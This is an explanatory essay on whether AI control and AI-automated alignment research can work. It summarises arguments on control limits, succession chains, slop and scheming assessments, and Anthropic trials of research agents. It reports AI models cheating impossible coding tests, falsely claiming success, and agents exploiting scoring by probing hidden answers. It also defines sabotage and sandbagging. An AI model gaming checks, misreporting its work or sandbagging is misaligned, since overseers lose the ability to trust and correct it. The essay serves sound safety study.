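Control can be useful even if it cannot contain a superintelligence. If people can build a trustworthy successor AI while their AIs are still weak enough to control, human safeguards never have to contain a superintelligence. If they cannot, control is much closer to useless. It would then only postpone the danger, and safety would depend on nobody building AIs too capable to control.

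Even then, the delay might have some value. One use Greenblatt listed for early AIs in the dialogue was a partnership between their developers and governments to stop anyone from building stronger ones for a long time. A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* suggested another exception. If the most capable AI that anyone can build is only just able to take over, control could stop it and might be a permanent solution. Few participants in this debate expect progress to end at that point.

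Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that AIs below the ceiling could be capable enough. Suppose making all earlier human safety work obsolete would take 30 years of research without AI, and setting up the safeguards takes three months. AIs that speed research up 30 times would finish the research in a year, for a total of 15 months. AIs that speed it up 3,000 times would finish it in a few days, but the safeguards would still take three months. The more powerful AIs would therefore save only about a year and be far more dangerous.

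There could also be too little time for the research in the example. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think a company that races ahead may have less than a year before its AIs become uncontrollable. They hope leading developers will hold back, and they guess that these developers will by default be one to three years ahead of others who might impose large risks. The research would fit comfortably within a three-year lead but not within a one-year lead.

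Others expect even less time near human level. *The Problem* argues that AIs are unlikely to stay near the level of the best human scientists for long, partly because developers can add computing power to an AI much more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. *Ryan Greenblatt*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode about AIs that improve themselves, discusses whether AI might go from human level to tens of billions of superintelligences within a year or so. The host has long been sceptical because he expects shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow the process. According to the episode's headline, human-level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032.

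A very fast jump in capability would also test some of control's assumptions. In *Does the AI control agenda broadly rely on no FOOM being possible?* ("FOOM" is slang for such a jump), one participant worried that control research concentrates on threats such as AIs secretly obtaining more computing power. If better software alone could make an AI vastly more capable, guarding the hardware would achieve much less. But the participant agreed with another that the leading developer could still devote part of its computing power to safety research during the jump. So a fast jump need not reduce how much research AIs do, but it would leave people less time to supervise that research.

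### A chain of successors

Wentworth challenges the hope of getting safely past the capability level at which control fails, pointing out that each generation of AI must both stay harmless and do real work on aligning the next. Each generation must also get its successor to do both, and the people who build the first useful AI must get that AI to do both. If a generation harms nobody but passes on a bad alignment solution, the process fails just as surely as if that generation had rebelled.

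Some people see the same chain as a reason for optimism. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* quotes their argument that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, perhaps indefinitely. It predicts that developers will easily shape AIs with rewards up to some level of capability, but argues that only a superhumanly capable system could design and oversee another one. If so, a difficult step in the chain is getting the first trustworthy superhuman overseer, and Carlsmith thinks this is also where people will need to understand motives.

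Even if each hand-over from one generation to the next is likely to succeed, the whole chain may well fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are five hand-overs and that each has a 90% chance of success, whatever happened in the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Even 90% is ambitious, since reaching it takes, for example, a 95% chance that the successor is safe and, given that, a 95% chance that it does the necessary work well.

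| Illustrative assumption about five hand-overs | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each 90% reliable, failures independent | 59% |
| Each 98% reliable, failures independent | 90% |
| Each 90% reliable, all succeed or fail together | 90% |
| Each 90% reliable, half of failures repaired in time | 77% |
| Each 90% reliable, four-fifths of failures repaired in time | 90% |

If failures are correlated, the overall chance of success can be higher than multiplying the five probabilities suggests. For example, all five hand-overs might depend on whether one alignment method is sound. If they all succeed or fail together, the overall chance of success is 90%, the same as for a single hand-over. But a common cause of failure also makes repair less likely, because an AI that ought to notice a flaw in its successor may have the same flaw.

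EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a related danger. People depend on AI help to keep their oversight up to date, but the AIs keep helping only as long as people can catch and correct any tendency not to cooperate. If oversight falls behind, people also lose the help they need to catch up, and the loss of control becomes stable.

If people can repair failures, hand-overs do not have to be nearly perfect at the first attempt. Repairing four-fifths of the failures in the example has the same effect as raising the reliability of each hand-over from 90% to 98%. But people have to notice an error first, which may be hard if the flawed work is convincing, and they need time to correct it before the next generation takes over. Five hand-overs in one year would leave about ten weeks for each. The same number would be much safer if each took two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence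 Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that speeds up its own development, identifies the time each round of self-improvement takes as a pivotal but neglected factor.

The example also assumes that every hand-over is equally reliable. A trustworthy and very capable successor might manage the later ones better than people managed the first, as Clymer hopes. In that case, most of the risk lies in the first hand-over, which people have to judge for themselves. If instead each generation understands its successor less well than the last did, the hand-overs become less reliable over time. Wentworth is right that safe behaviour in the first generation is not enough, but he does not show which of these patterns to expect.

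### Methods that may not carry over

Wentworth also doubts that what researchers learn about preventing scheming in today's AIs will still be useful if control stops working on stronger ones. He thinks most current alignment work will fail to carry over even across fairly minor changes in AI.

His example starts from o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. If developers reached much more powerful AI by making that reasoning several orders of magnitude longer, it would resemble the written record of an entire society. People could read only a tiny fraction of it, and spot checks would help little because each passage would depend on so much context. Summarising the record accurately would be a major research problem. Some part of this "society" would probably be thinking about deception even if the system as a whole was well aligned. The words might also have little to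 do with the results, as in a charity whose staff constantly discuss poverty but do little to reduce it.

Elsewhere in the thread, Wentworth guessed that strong AI was still about one major breakthrough away, comparable to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If so, a good record of controlling present models would be evidence about the wrong kind of system. In his dialogue with the sceptic, Greenblatt called large changes in how AIs are trained and how they think "a serious concern". He thought it was hard to be confident about control in advance, but he saw general reasons to expect it to be roughly possible unless AIs had an unlucky combination of abilities.

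Advocates of control have a partial answer, which is that developers can try to defeat the safeguards again with each new model, on the work it will actually do, rather than assume that safeguards for one model will hold for the next. One commenter on *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* said that the ability to retest was much of control's appeal, and that researchers should now concentrate on preparing to run such tests when they matter. On this view, Wentworth's objection applies more to particular results than to the practice of testing.

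Repeated testing still depends on some features of current AI. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect a red team, the people who search for attacks, to have an advantage partly because current language models can do little extended reasoning except in words that people can read. A key question for them is whether future AIs will reason at length in a form that people cannot interpret. If they do, control could fail at a lower level of capability than it would for AIs that reason in readable words.

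In the dialogue, Greenblatt described another bad case, in which the best way to build a controllable AI relies on searching through possible solutions, and scaling up that search is enough to produce an uncontrollable one. AI below the ceiling would then be useful, but anyone who had it could go past the ceiling by buying more computing power.

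## Convincing but wrong research from AIs that are not scheming

Wentworth's main objection to control is that slop can ruin alignment research even if no AI is scheming. Control's safeguards exist to stop hostile acts, so they do little to prevent this. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues later set out the danger more formally in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). All four work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

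### What counts as slop

In everyday use, slop is the low-quality text and imagery that people mass-produce with AI and put online. *On slop*, an essay about AI writing, points out that the word covers both bad thinking in a polished form and a recognisable AI style, which often occur together. Only the bad thinking matters for alignment research, because people could die if someone relies on an elegant argument that contains an error. A correct proof is still useful even if its style is irritating.

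Suppose an AI argues that a certain training method removes hostile aims, and its reviewers miss a faulty step. If the AI put the fault there on purpose to serve a hidden objective, this is research sabotage. If it could have given a sound argument but deliberately gave a worse one, this is sandbagging. If it was only producing the kind of work its training had rewarded, the argument is slop.

Sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, is one cause of slop. The AI might have defended the training method because the researcher who asked had invented it.

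Slop also differs from a failure that everyone can see. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the case in which people and AIs work together, find no way to align the next model, and know they have failed.

The line between slop and deception is somewhat blurry. An AI that cheats on a programming test to get a better score may be behaving dishonestly, but Bowkis and colleagues would not necessarily call it a schemer. Much of the bad research they worry about could come from AIs like this, which have no plan against anyone but cut corners when a task is hard.

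### Wentworth's story

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth describes a scenario in which convincing but wrong research could lead to extinction. A company builds an early transformative AI and notices that it can greatly speed up research. The company's alignment team asks it to solve the alignment of superintelligence, and it returns work that looks fine at first glance. The team cannot safely test the solution on a real superintelligence, and it cannot judge the work well by reading it because its experience is with aligning present-day AIs. The team decides the problem is solved. The company then applies the solution and lets its AIs improve themselves rapidly. By the time anyone notices the mistake, if anyone does, it is too late to correct it.

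Wentworth calls this the median way that everyone dies. He says he arrived at it by extrapolating from how the major AI companies behave now. He gives no probabilities for the individual steps, so readers have to judge for themselves how likely the whole sequence is.

He also lists variants of the story, including some in which the organisation fails. The company might never ask its alignment team to use the AI for this purpose, or its leaders might want the team mainly to make the project look safe. The team might also find a real solution that a large, clumsy organisation then simplifies until it no longer works.

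In the other variants, the researchers fool themselves. A sycophantic AI might supply clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will work. The team might ask the AI to attack its own proposal or prove it sound, and receive arguments with subtle and lethal gaps. Wentworth expects this because finding an argument that sounds good to a particular group of researchers is much easier than solving the problem. Somebody might also design a test to tell real solutions from slop and fail to notice that it measures something else.

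One variant is especially awkward for control's advocates. Researchers examine the AI with good tools, correctly conclude that it is not scheming, and then trust its answers. But an honest AI can be wrong, and knowing its motives doesn't help the researchers judge whether its solution would work on a superintelligence.

One commenter on the essay objected that the problems on the list give no reason to single out control. The commenter argued that no technical research can make a reckless company listen to its alignment team, and that researchers who fool themselves would ruin every kind of safety research. Wentworth replied that technical understanding does help organisations behave well. When people understand a field as thoroughly as they understand electrical engineering, company leaders can use the knowledge, officials can base rules on it, and average researchers can work without confusing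 themselves. He conceded that several other kinds of safety research suffer from the same problems to some extent. His list is therefore more useful as an account of how AI-run alignment research could fail than as an argument for moving money from control to another field.

An AI that produces slop when people ask it about alignment could still help a company reach superintelligence, even if some of its ideas for making AI more capable are slop too. Developers can find out much more easily whether a capabilities idea works than whether an alignment idea does. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. If an idea is bad, they usually lose some time and computing power.

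Alignment researchers want to know what an AI would do if it had a real opportunity to cause harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Deploying an AI is the most direct way to learn whether it is safe to deploy, but also the most dangerous. The same AI could therefore be good at making its successors more capable but bad at making them safe.

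### How training rewards persuasive errors

AI companies train their models partly on human approval. People score the models' answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This works well when the scorers can recognise a good answer. Random scoring mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers.

Wentworth is concerned about mistakes that don't cancel out. He argues that in fields where answers are hard to check, judges have systematic and predictable biases, and work that suits those biases can score higher than correct work. Suppose reviewers overrate proposals that resemble research they already admire. They might give 8 out of 10 to a familiar-looking proposal with a hidden flaw, and 6 to a sound one that uses unfamiliar ideas. Training would then make the AI more likely to write proposals like the flawed one, even if it didn't know about the flaw or have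 any view of its reviewers.

More training on reviewers' judgments can make the problem worse. Reviewers mark down the errors they notice, so training removes those and leaves the ones they miss. An AI's work could improve by every measure its reviewers have while its remaining errors become harder to find.

One way to check an AI's work is to ask it again, and Shlegeris had suggested something similar to protect against lies. If the AI has to answer a question twice, with different wording and an explanation each time, it should have trouble inventing the same falsehood twice. Wentworth replied that a wrong answer is rarely an arbitrary invention. The AI may make a mistake that comes naturally when reasoning about the question. It may give the kind of argument its user finds most natural, even though that kind of argument overlooks major problems. Or it may repeat the view of most experts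 because training has rewarded it for agreeing with them, when a few dissenters are right. In all these cases, it can give the same wrong answer however many times it is asked.

Another participant doubted that there is almost always one obvious mistake for an AI to settle on. This participant also suggested that researchers could work out where tempting mistakes are likely and examine those places more closely. That seems reasonable for mistakes people can anticipate, but it helps less with an error the whole field shares, since nobody would think to look for it.

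Some people think a sufficiently capable AI would avoid the problem by itself. One commenter argued that an AI at least as good as the commenter at alignment research ought to know when it is writing slop, just as a writer paid by the word knows when they are padding. The commenter asked how many of the failures Wentworth described would still happen if the AI knew about them and was actively trying to prevent them.

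Wentworth thought that the AI need not know its research is wrong. He described a very capable language model that has learned only to predict text. It writes alignment research as good as the commenter's when given one prompt, but writes slop when given another, because it is accurately predicting what a less competent person would write. While predicting that person's text, it has no reason to consider what a better researcher would have said. He also saw no reason why an AI that was aware of these failures would try to prevent them. Trying to prevent them would not help it predict text more accurately or earn a higher reward, so training would not encourage it.

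His reply shows that great ability does not guarantee good research, but it leaves open whether developers could train an AI to care about getting alignment right. If they could reward correct work instead of convincing work, training would favour the effort the commenter had in mind, but they would first need judges who can tell the two apart. An AI that knew its work was wrong and presented it as sound would also be a different problem from the one Wentworth describes, because researchers could look inside the AI for awareness of the error.

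### Judging whether the next AI is safe

Bowkis and colleagues, like Wentworth, consider a chain of AIs in which each helps to align the next. Every round ends with what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the next AI is to be scheming. The assessment could be a formal written argument, a report on risks, or one person's judgement. The company wants it to show a low risk, but also needs the estimate to be calibrated, so that if the company puts the risk at 1% for each of a hundred AIs, about one should turn out to be a schemer.

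If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new AI and makes it one of the researchers who will assess its successor. So the assessors also have to estimate whether people will be able to judge the new AI's research well enough for the next round.

Wentworth describes a false solution to the alignment of superintelligence, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about false reassurance that the next model is safe. They argue that honest AIs can mistakenly judge a scheming model to be safe. Control might still contain that model if it is weak enough and the company keeps its safeguards in place, but a reassuring assessment would give the company a reason to relax them.

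One commenter on an online summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* thought that the criticism applied only to a naive plan. Many people hope that AIs will build a complete theory of alignment, doing in years what might take humans centuries, rather than just run safety tests on their successors. This would be a different kind of research, but somebody would still have to decide whether the theory was right and whether it applied to the AI the company had built. If people cannot make those judgements reliably, the theory could mislead them as badly as the safety tests could.

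Following Leike, Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, for example, even though few people could define exactly what makes it one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed.

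Much of science consists of such tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists recovered from errors like this because they could keep testing their ideas. Psychologists find it harder to test theirs conclusively, and their field corrects itself less well. In alignment, researchers might discover an error only by deploying a dangerous AI.

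Alignment researchers face at least three fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The first is interpreting their measurements. They cannot directly measure how an advanced AI would behave if it could do serious harm, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on models they deliberately made misaligned, and then judge how far the results apply to the AI they care about. The second task is combining many uncertain results into one assessment, and the third is choosing which lines of research deserve more effort.

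*Automated alignment researchers* (2026), from Anthropic, separates failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, from tasks that people find hard to supervise. But work that seems easy to measure can still involve judgement calls. An AI that searches a model for dangerous behaviour has to choose what to look for, how to set up the situation, and how to interpret and report what the model did. A human may set the goal and approve the final report without seeing most of these choices.

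Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make most of the important judgements at first. Later, AIs would invent new research methods and measures and assemble the safety assessments themselves, perhaps using concepts that people do not know. By then, the human researchers would resemble a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

A commenter who works on testing robots and other physical AI systems thought the hard part was smaller than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers in that field can measure whether their tests have covered the relevant situations, and once they find a failure, they can often turn it into a routine check. On this view, the hard cases are mostly systems that behave differently because someone is measuring them. The commenter acknowledged that the method does not help combine related evidence and cannot establish whether a measurement has anything to do with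 alignment. Those are two of the judgements that matter most for an overall safety assessment.

### Ten reassuring tests

A single piece of research can introduce errors into an assessment. Bowkis and colleagues note that current AIs already write compelling but false mathematical proofs and oversell unfinished work. They cite company reports from April 2026 on impossible coding tasks. By default, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of its attempts. Both companies have since released newer models, and impossible tasks create an unusually strong temptation to fake success. Still, the figures show how an AI can behave when it cannot do what people ask but might satisfy them by pretending it has. Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

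One error of this kind can affect a lot of later research. If an AI proposes a flawed measure of alignment, and other AIs spend months improving models according to that measure, the flaw affects all of their results.

An assessment can also be wrong even when each piece of research is sound within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI is not scheming. Together, the papers make a strong case if they are independent. But they might all assume the same theory of how AI assistants behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

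A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance before any testing that the new AI is scheming. The company runs ten tests. A safe AI always passes, and a schemer passes each test half the time. The AI passes all ten.

If the tests are independent, a schemer would pass all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. Out of 1,024 safe AIs and 1,024 schemers, all the safe ones and about one schemer would pass. An AI that passes all ten therefore has a 1 in 1,025 chance of being a schemer, or about 0.1%.

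Now suppose that all ten tests rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, a schemer passes every test. Of the 1,024 schemers, about 205 would pass for this reason and about one more would pass by luck. The 1,230 AIs with perfect records would then include 206 schemers, or about one in six, while the company would believe that the risk was one in a thousand.

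| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if tests are independent | With a 5% chance that a shared assumption is false | With a 20% chance that a shared assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0% | 7.4% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 4.8% | 16.7% |

After the first ten tests, more of the same kind barely lower the risk. However many the AI passes, the risk stays near 17% unless people become more confident in the shared assumption. One test that did not depend on the assumption would lower the risk much more. If a schemer also had a 50% chance of passing that test, and the AI passed, the risk would fall from 17% to about 9%.

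Part of the mistake in this example is in the estimate for each test. Allowing for the possibly false assumption raises a schemer's chance of passing any one test from 50% to 60%. If the company corrects this but still treats the tests as independent, it will put the risk after ten passes at about 0.6%. The rest of the gap, from 0.6% to 17%, comes from combining the results wrongly.

A commenter on the paper's summary compared this mistake to how banks priced bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks had estimated how likely loans were to fail together using data from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was reasonable for that period, but the banks' combined position was disastrous when prices fell. The commenter doubted that a better way of combining the evidence would have saved them, because nobody involved had a reason to question the assumption that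 defined what counted as evidence.

Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, for instance when two papers use the same technique. Others may be invisible until circumstances change. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a new AI that learns to interfere with its own training, which would make every paper that had treated this as impossible unreliable at once. Basing an assessment on fewer papers would make the connections between them easier to trace, but if an AI chose the most important papers, people would have to trust its choice.

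### Why an AI's errors may be harder to find than a person's

Human researchers also make mistakes, share assumptions and persuade one another of things that aren't true. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and their example of the aether is a purely human error. But they offer five reasons to expect these problems to be worse in AI research.

Human researchers want to impress their reviewers, but training on approval shapes an AI to do so far more directly. A larger share of the errors an AI still makes after training will therefore be ones that reviewers tend to miss.

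AIs may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so a human reviewer may not think to check for them. For example, an AI designing a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. This error is easy to correct once someone has noticed it, but models can also detect much subtler clues about who wrote a text and why.

AIs doing research also lack variety. Human scientists have different teachers and experiences, and some build careers by proving others wrong. Thousands of copies of one AI share the same training and will often share the same blind spots.

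The amount of research adds to the difficulty. A safety assessment might draw on far more papers than any human team could produce, with more hidden connections among them, while reviewers are under pressure to work quickly. The number of errors could grow even if each paper were as reliable as one written by humans.

Finally, the solution may be beyond human understanding. An argument about how to align a superintelligence might use concepts that people do not have, or depend on patterns that an AI has learned from more data than any person could read. In that case, even careful reviewers with unlimited time could not find an error in the argument.

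These are reasons to expect more errors in AI research, but Bowkis and colleagues do not test this by comparing it with human research. They write that AI-made alignment research "could" contain more errors after human review than equivalent human work, and they propose experiments to measure how well AIs perform on such tasks. The reasons differ in strength. The lack of variety follows fairly directly from how companies use AI, and it would matter even if each AI were as careful as a good scientist. The last reason applies mainly to later work, when AIs have moved well beyond methods that people know. Having many AIs do research could also be an advantage, since they can easily repeat one another's experiments. This would catch accidents and faulty code, but not an assumption that all the AIs share.

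### Success in other sciences

AIs might show that they can do real research by succeeding in fields other than alignment. A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* imagined AIs that solve long-standing puzzles in physics or biology and make surprising predictions that turn out to be true. People would then know these AIs can produce more than slop.

Wentworth expected the same AIs to make real breakthroughs in those fields and produce slop in alignment. Problems with answers that are hard to check differ systematically from those with answers that are easy to check, so skill at one kind may not carry over to the other. Training also widens the gap in skill, because a false answer to a mathematical problem earns no reward if someone can check it, while a false answer about alignment may earn a high one. He pointed out that AIs in early 2025 were already most impressive in mathematics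 and programming competitions, where checking is easiest. But he was less sure that the pattern would continue if a major breakthrough changed how developers build AI.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about experimental alignment research because it looks to him like normal science, which people have a good record of judging. But he warns that mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment. AIs may also transform the other sciences too late to help, after developers have lost much of the time they needed for alignment.

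An AI's record of discoveries in biology would therefore be fairly good evidence that it can design and run alignment experiments. It would be much weaker evidence that the AI can judge what those experiments imply about a more capable successor, and the safety assessment depends on that judgement.

### Whether people would trust the work

Wentworth's story requires people to believe what the AI produces. One commenter on the summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expected them to be more careful, because people usually give less weight to work by someone they don't fully trust. They would notice some slop, know there was more, and change their minds less in response to AI research than to research in which people had been closely involved. A company with millions of AI papers that look as good as human ones might learn only as much from them as from thousands of human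 papers. On this view, slop would mainly make research less productive, although people might still be too ready to accept weak evidence for things they already believed.

This seriously challenges the idea that developers would proceed confidently to disaster. A company that has little trust in its AIs' research has a reason to wait. But distrust would also remove much of the benefit control is supposed to provide. As a rough illustration, AIs that make research 30 times faster give people no advantage if their results deserve only one-thirtieth of the usual weight.

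General distrust may not correct the right error either. Suppose a cautious company counts the ten passed tests in the earlier example as only five. It would then put the chance of scheming at about 3% instead of 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the tests share a false assumption, the real risk is still more than five times that 3% estimate.

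## Whether AI-made alignment research can be checked, and what trials have shown

Carlsmith answers the problem of slop by dividing alignment research according to how well people can check it. He proposes that AIs start with research that people can test by experiment, then help find better ways to check the rest. Since he set out this plan in April 2025, researchers have tried AI agents on real research problems. The agents did very well when a score measured their success, but poorly when they had to judge it themselves.

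### Research people can test and research they can only argue about

Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it, regardless of the skill it took to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
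|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | They see whether a measured score went up | Making a model give fewer sycophantic answers |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Deciding whether a body of evidence shows that an AI is safe |

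In normal science, experiments keep correcting people's ideas, and people can usually agree on whether a proof is right. People have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research. Disagreements in philosophy and politics persist, and nobody can check a forecast when they have to decide whether to act on it.

Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are better placed than biologists or neuroscientists in one respect, because they can examine the inside of an AI model, change it, and repeat the experiment at the speed of a computer. Their experiments also often need less computing power than work on making AI more capable. They would lose this computing advantage if the usual way of training large models produced schemers, because they might then have to train many large models differently to learn how to avoid producing them.

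Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will require a good deal of conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an alignment MVP without major new ideas that no experiment could test. Developers don't have to do a lot of physics to build an AI that can do physics, and he thinks alignment could be similar. If he is wrong, developers will need AI help with conceptual research before they have an AI they can trust to do it.

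### Judging the work and judging its author

Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking the accuracy of a physics textbook can try to follow the equations or ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most people do some of both. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to have invented it. The same story would be much weaker evidence coming from a superintelligence, which could easily invent one.

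Scientists often have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to believe this of an AI, so they have to examine its work more closely. That may be difficult, since human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good.

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. They might divide a question into smaller ones and have AIs help with each, or listen to two AIs argue opposite sides. Carlsmith doubts that such methods can bridge every gap in expertise. A large team of untrained people could probably not assess new research in string theory, however well the work was divided. But an alignment MVP only has to match the best human researchers, so its judges face a smaller gap than they would with a superintelligence.

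Researchers can judge the process by studying generalisation, meaning how an AI's behaviour on some tasks carries over to others. Suppose people can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. Researchers could train an AI on problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Success there would be some evidence about how it would do at difficulty 3. Researchers could also look inside the AI for signs that it is trying to mislead them. A scheming AI could make the behavioural evidence misleading by performing differently when it mattered, so Carlsmith's plan also needs ways to detect or prevent scheming.

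He would use automated experimental researchers to test all these methods on a huge scale. For example, developers could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If the physicists succeeded, the method would have helped them judge work outside their expertise. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI help lets readers find the ones they had missed. They could test forecasting by asking an AI with older training data about events that have since happened. Methods that worked in these fields might help people judge conceptual alignment research.

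### Why the remedies are unproven

Bowkis and colleagues also regard generalisation and scalable oversight as the leading candidates, but argue that neither yet works for the judgements that matter most in a safety assessment.

Their example for generalisation is an AI designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. People cannot easily judge such designs, so they might instead train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns what makes models honest. If those tests measure honesty badly, the AI may learn only to predict their results. To check whether it has learned more, people would have to judge its new experiment, which they cannot easily do. Carlsmith's physics problems have the same limit. People can observe how well skill carries over up to the hardest problems they can mark, but beyond that they have to extrapolate.

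An AI's success at writing is weak evidence of how well it would do at tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Some people are encouraged that AIs already do well at tasks without clear criteria, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are good at recognising good writing, so developers could train for it directly.

They doubt two steps of scalable oversight, dividing a question into parts and recombining the answers. One part of a safety assessment might be deciding how far an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model applies to the AI a company wants to deploy, and experts could still disagree about that. Dividing the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true of alignment research.

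The answers then have to be combined. In a debate between AIs, a claim can rest on a chain of deductive steps, and a judge who finds one bad step can reject the claim. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain findings that may share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing scalable oversight methods do not handle this kind of combination satisfactorily.

They still propose some of the same experiments as Carlsmith, to test the remedies where somebody knows the right answer. These include tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and completed research whose results an AI has not seen.

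### An experiment in weak supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic worked on a small version of a central alignment problem. If AIs become more capable than people, people will have to train them with judgements that are worse than the AIs' own. The researchers imitated this by using a small, weak model to train a larger, stronger one.

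In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The weak model labelled the strong model's training examples and made many mistakes. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher was right 60% of the time and a strong model trained on correct labels was right 80% of the time, a score of 0.23 would correspond to about 65% and 0.97 to about 79%.

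Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, much longer than the two humans, and cost about $18,000. They could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Still, they found successful methods in directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

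According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated alignment researchers*, the best method also worked on other kinds of data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming.

When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the tools Anthropic uses to train its products, they found no improvement they could distinguish from chance. According to Anthropic's summary, this was the most effective method, but according to the full account, it was a different one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the best method would work on a large commercial model. The researchers suspect they applied the method badly, but they also warn that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

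Some agents also exploited the scoring. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and used this instead of learning from the teacher. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but none of them had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Some of the shortcuts worked even on the harder test questions the researchers had set aside to expose them.

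The agents also tended to settle quickly on the same few approaches, as one would expect if copies of one model share blind spots. When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described starting point, the group made faster progress and reached a higher score.

For now, the researchers can understand the agents' methods, and they say that checking them takes far less time than inventing them would. They expect the methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for their scores. They also see weak-to-strong training as a possible way to make AIs better at research that nobody can score directly. This would only work if the methods carried over from choosing between chatbot answers to judging research, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet verify whether they do.

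### Ten failures with benchmarks

Anthropic's next study was broader and had stronger protection against cheating. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to find training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and making up facts. The researchers chose these failures partly because other people had already built tests for them, so "well-characterized" is an important limit. A blog version omits it from its bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

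Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve every benchmark to get a good overall score. The program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger AI.

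For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The researchers tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the gains remained. They also used Petri, a tool that simulates difficult situations over several turns of conversation to provoke misbehaviour, and found improvements for almost every failure. These checks make it much less likely that the agents had only learned to pass particular tests. Results did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

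The gains were real but often far from complete. When the researchers tested parts of their system on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

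The setup favored the agents. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability, which suggests that small practical problems can do a lot of harm to an untested idea. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and that people can then refine them.

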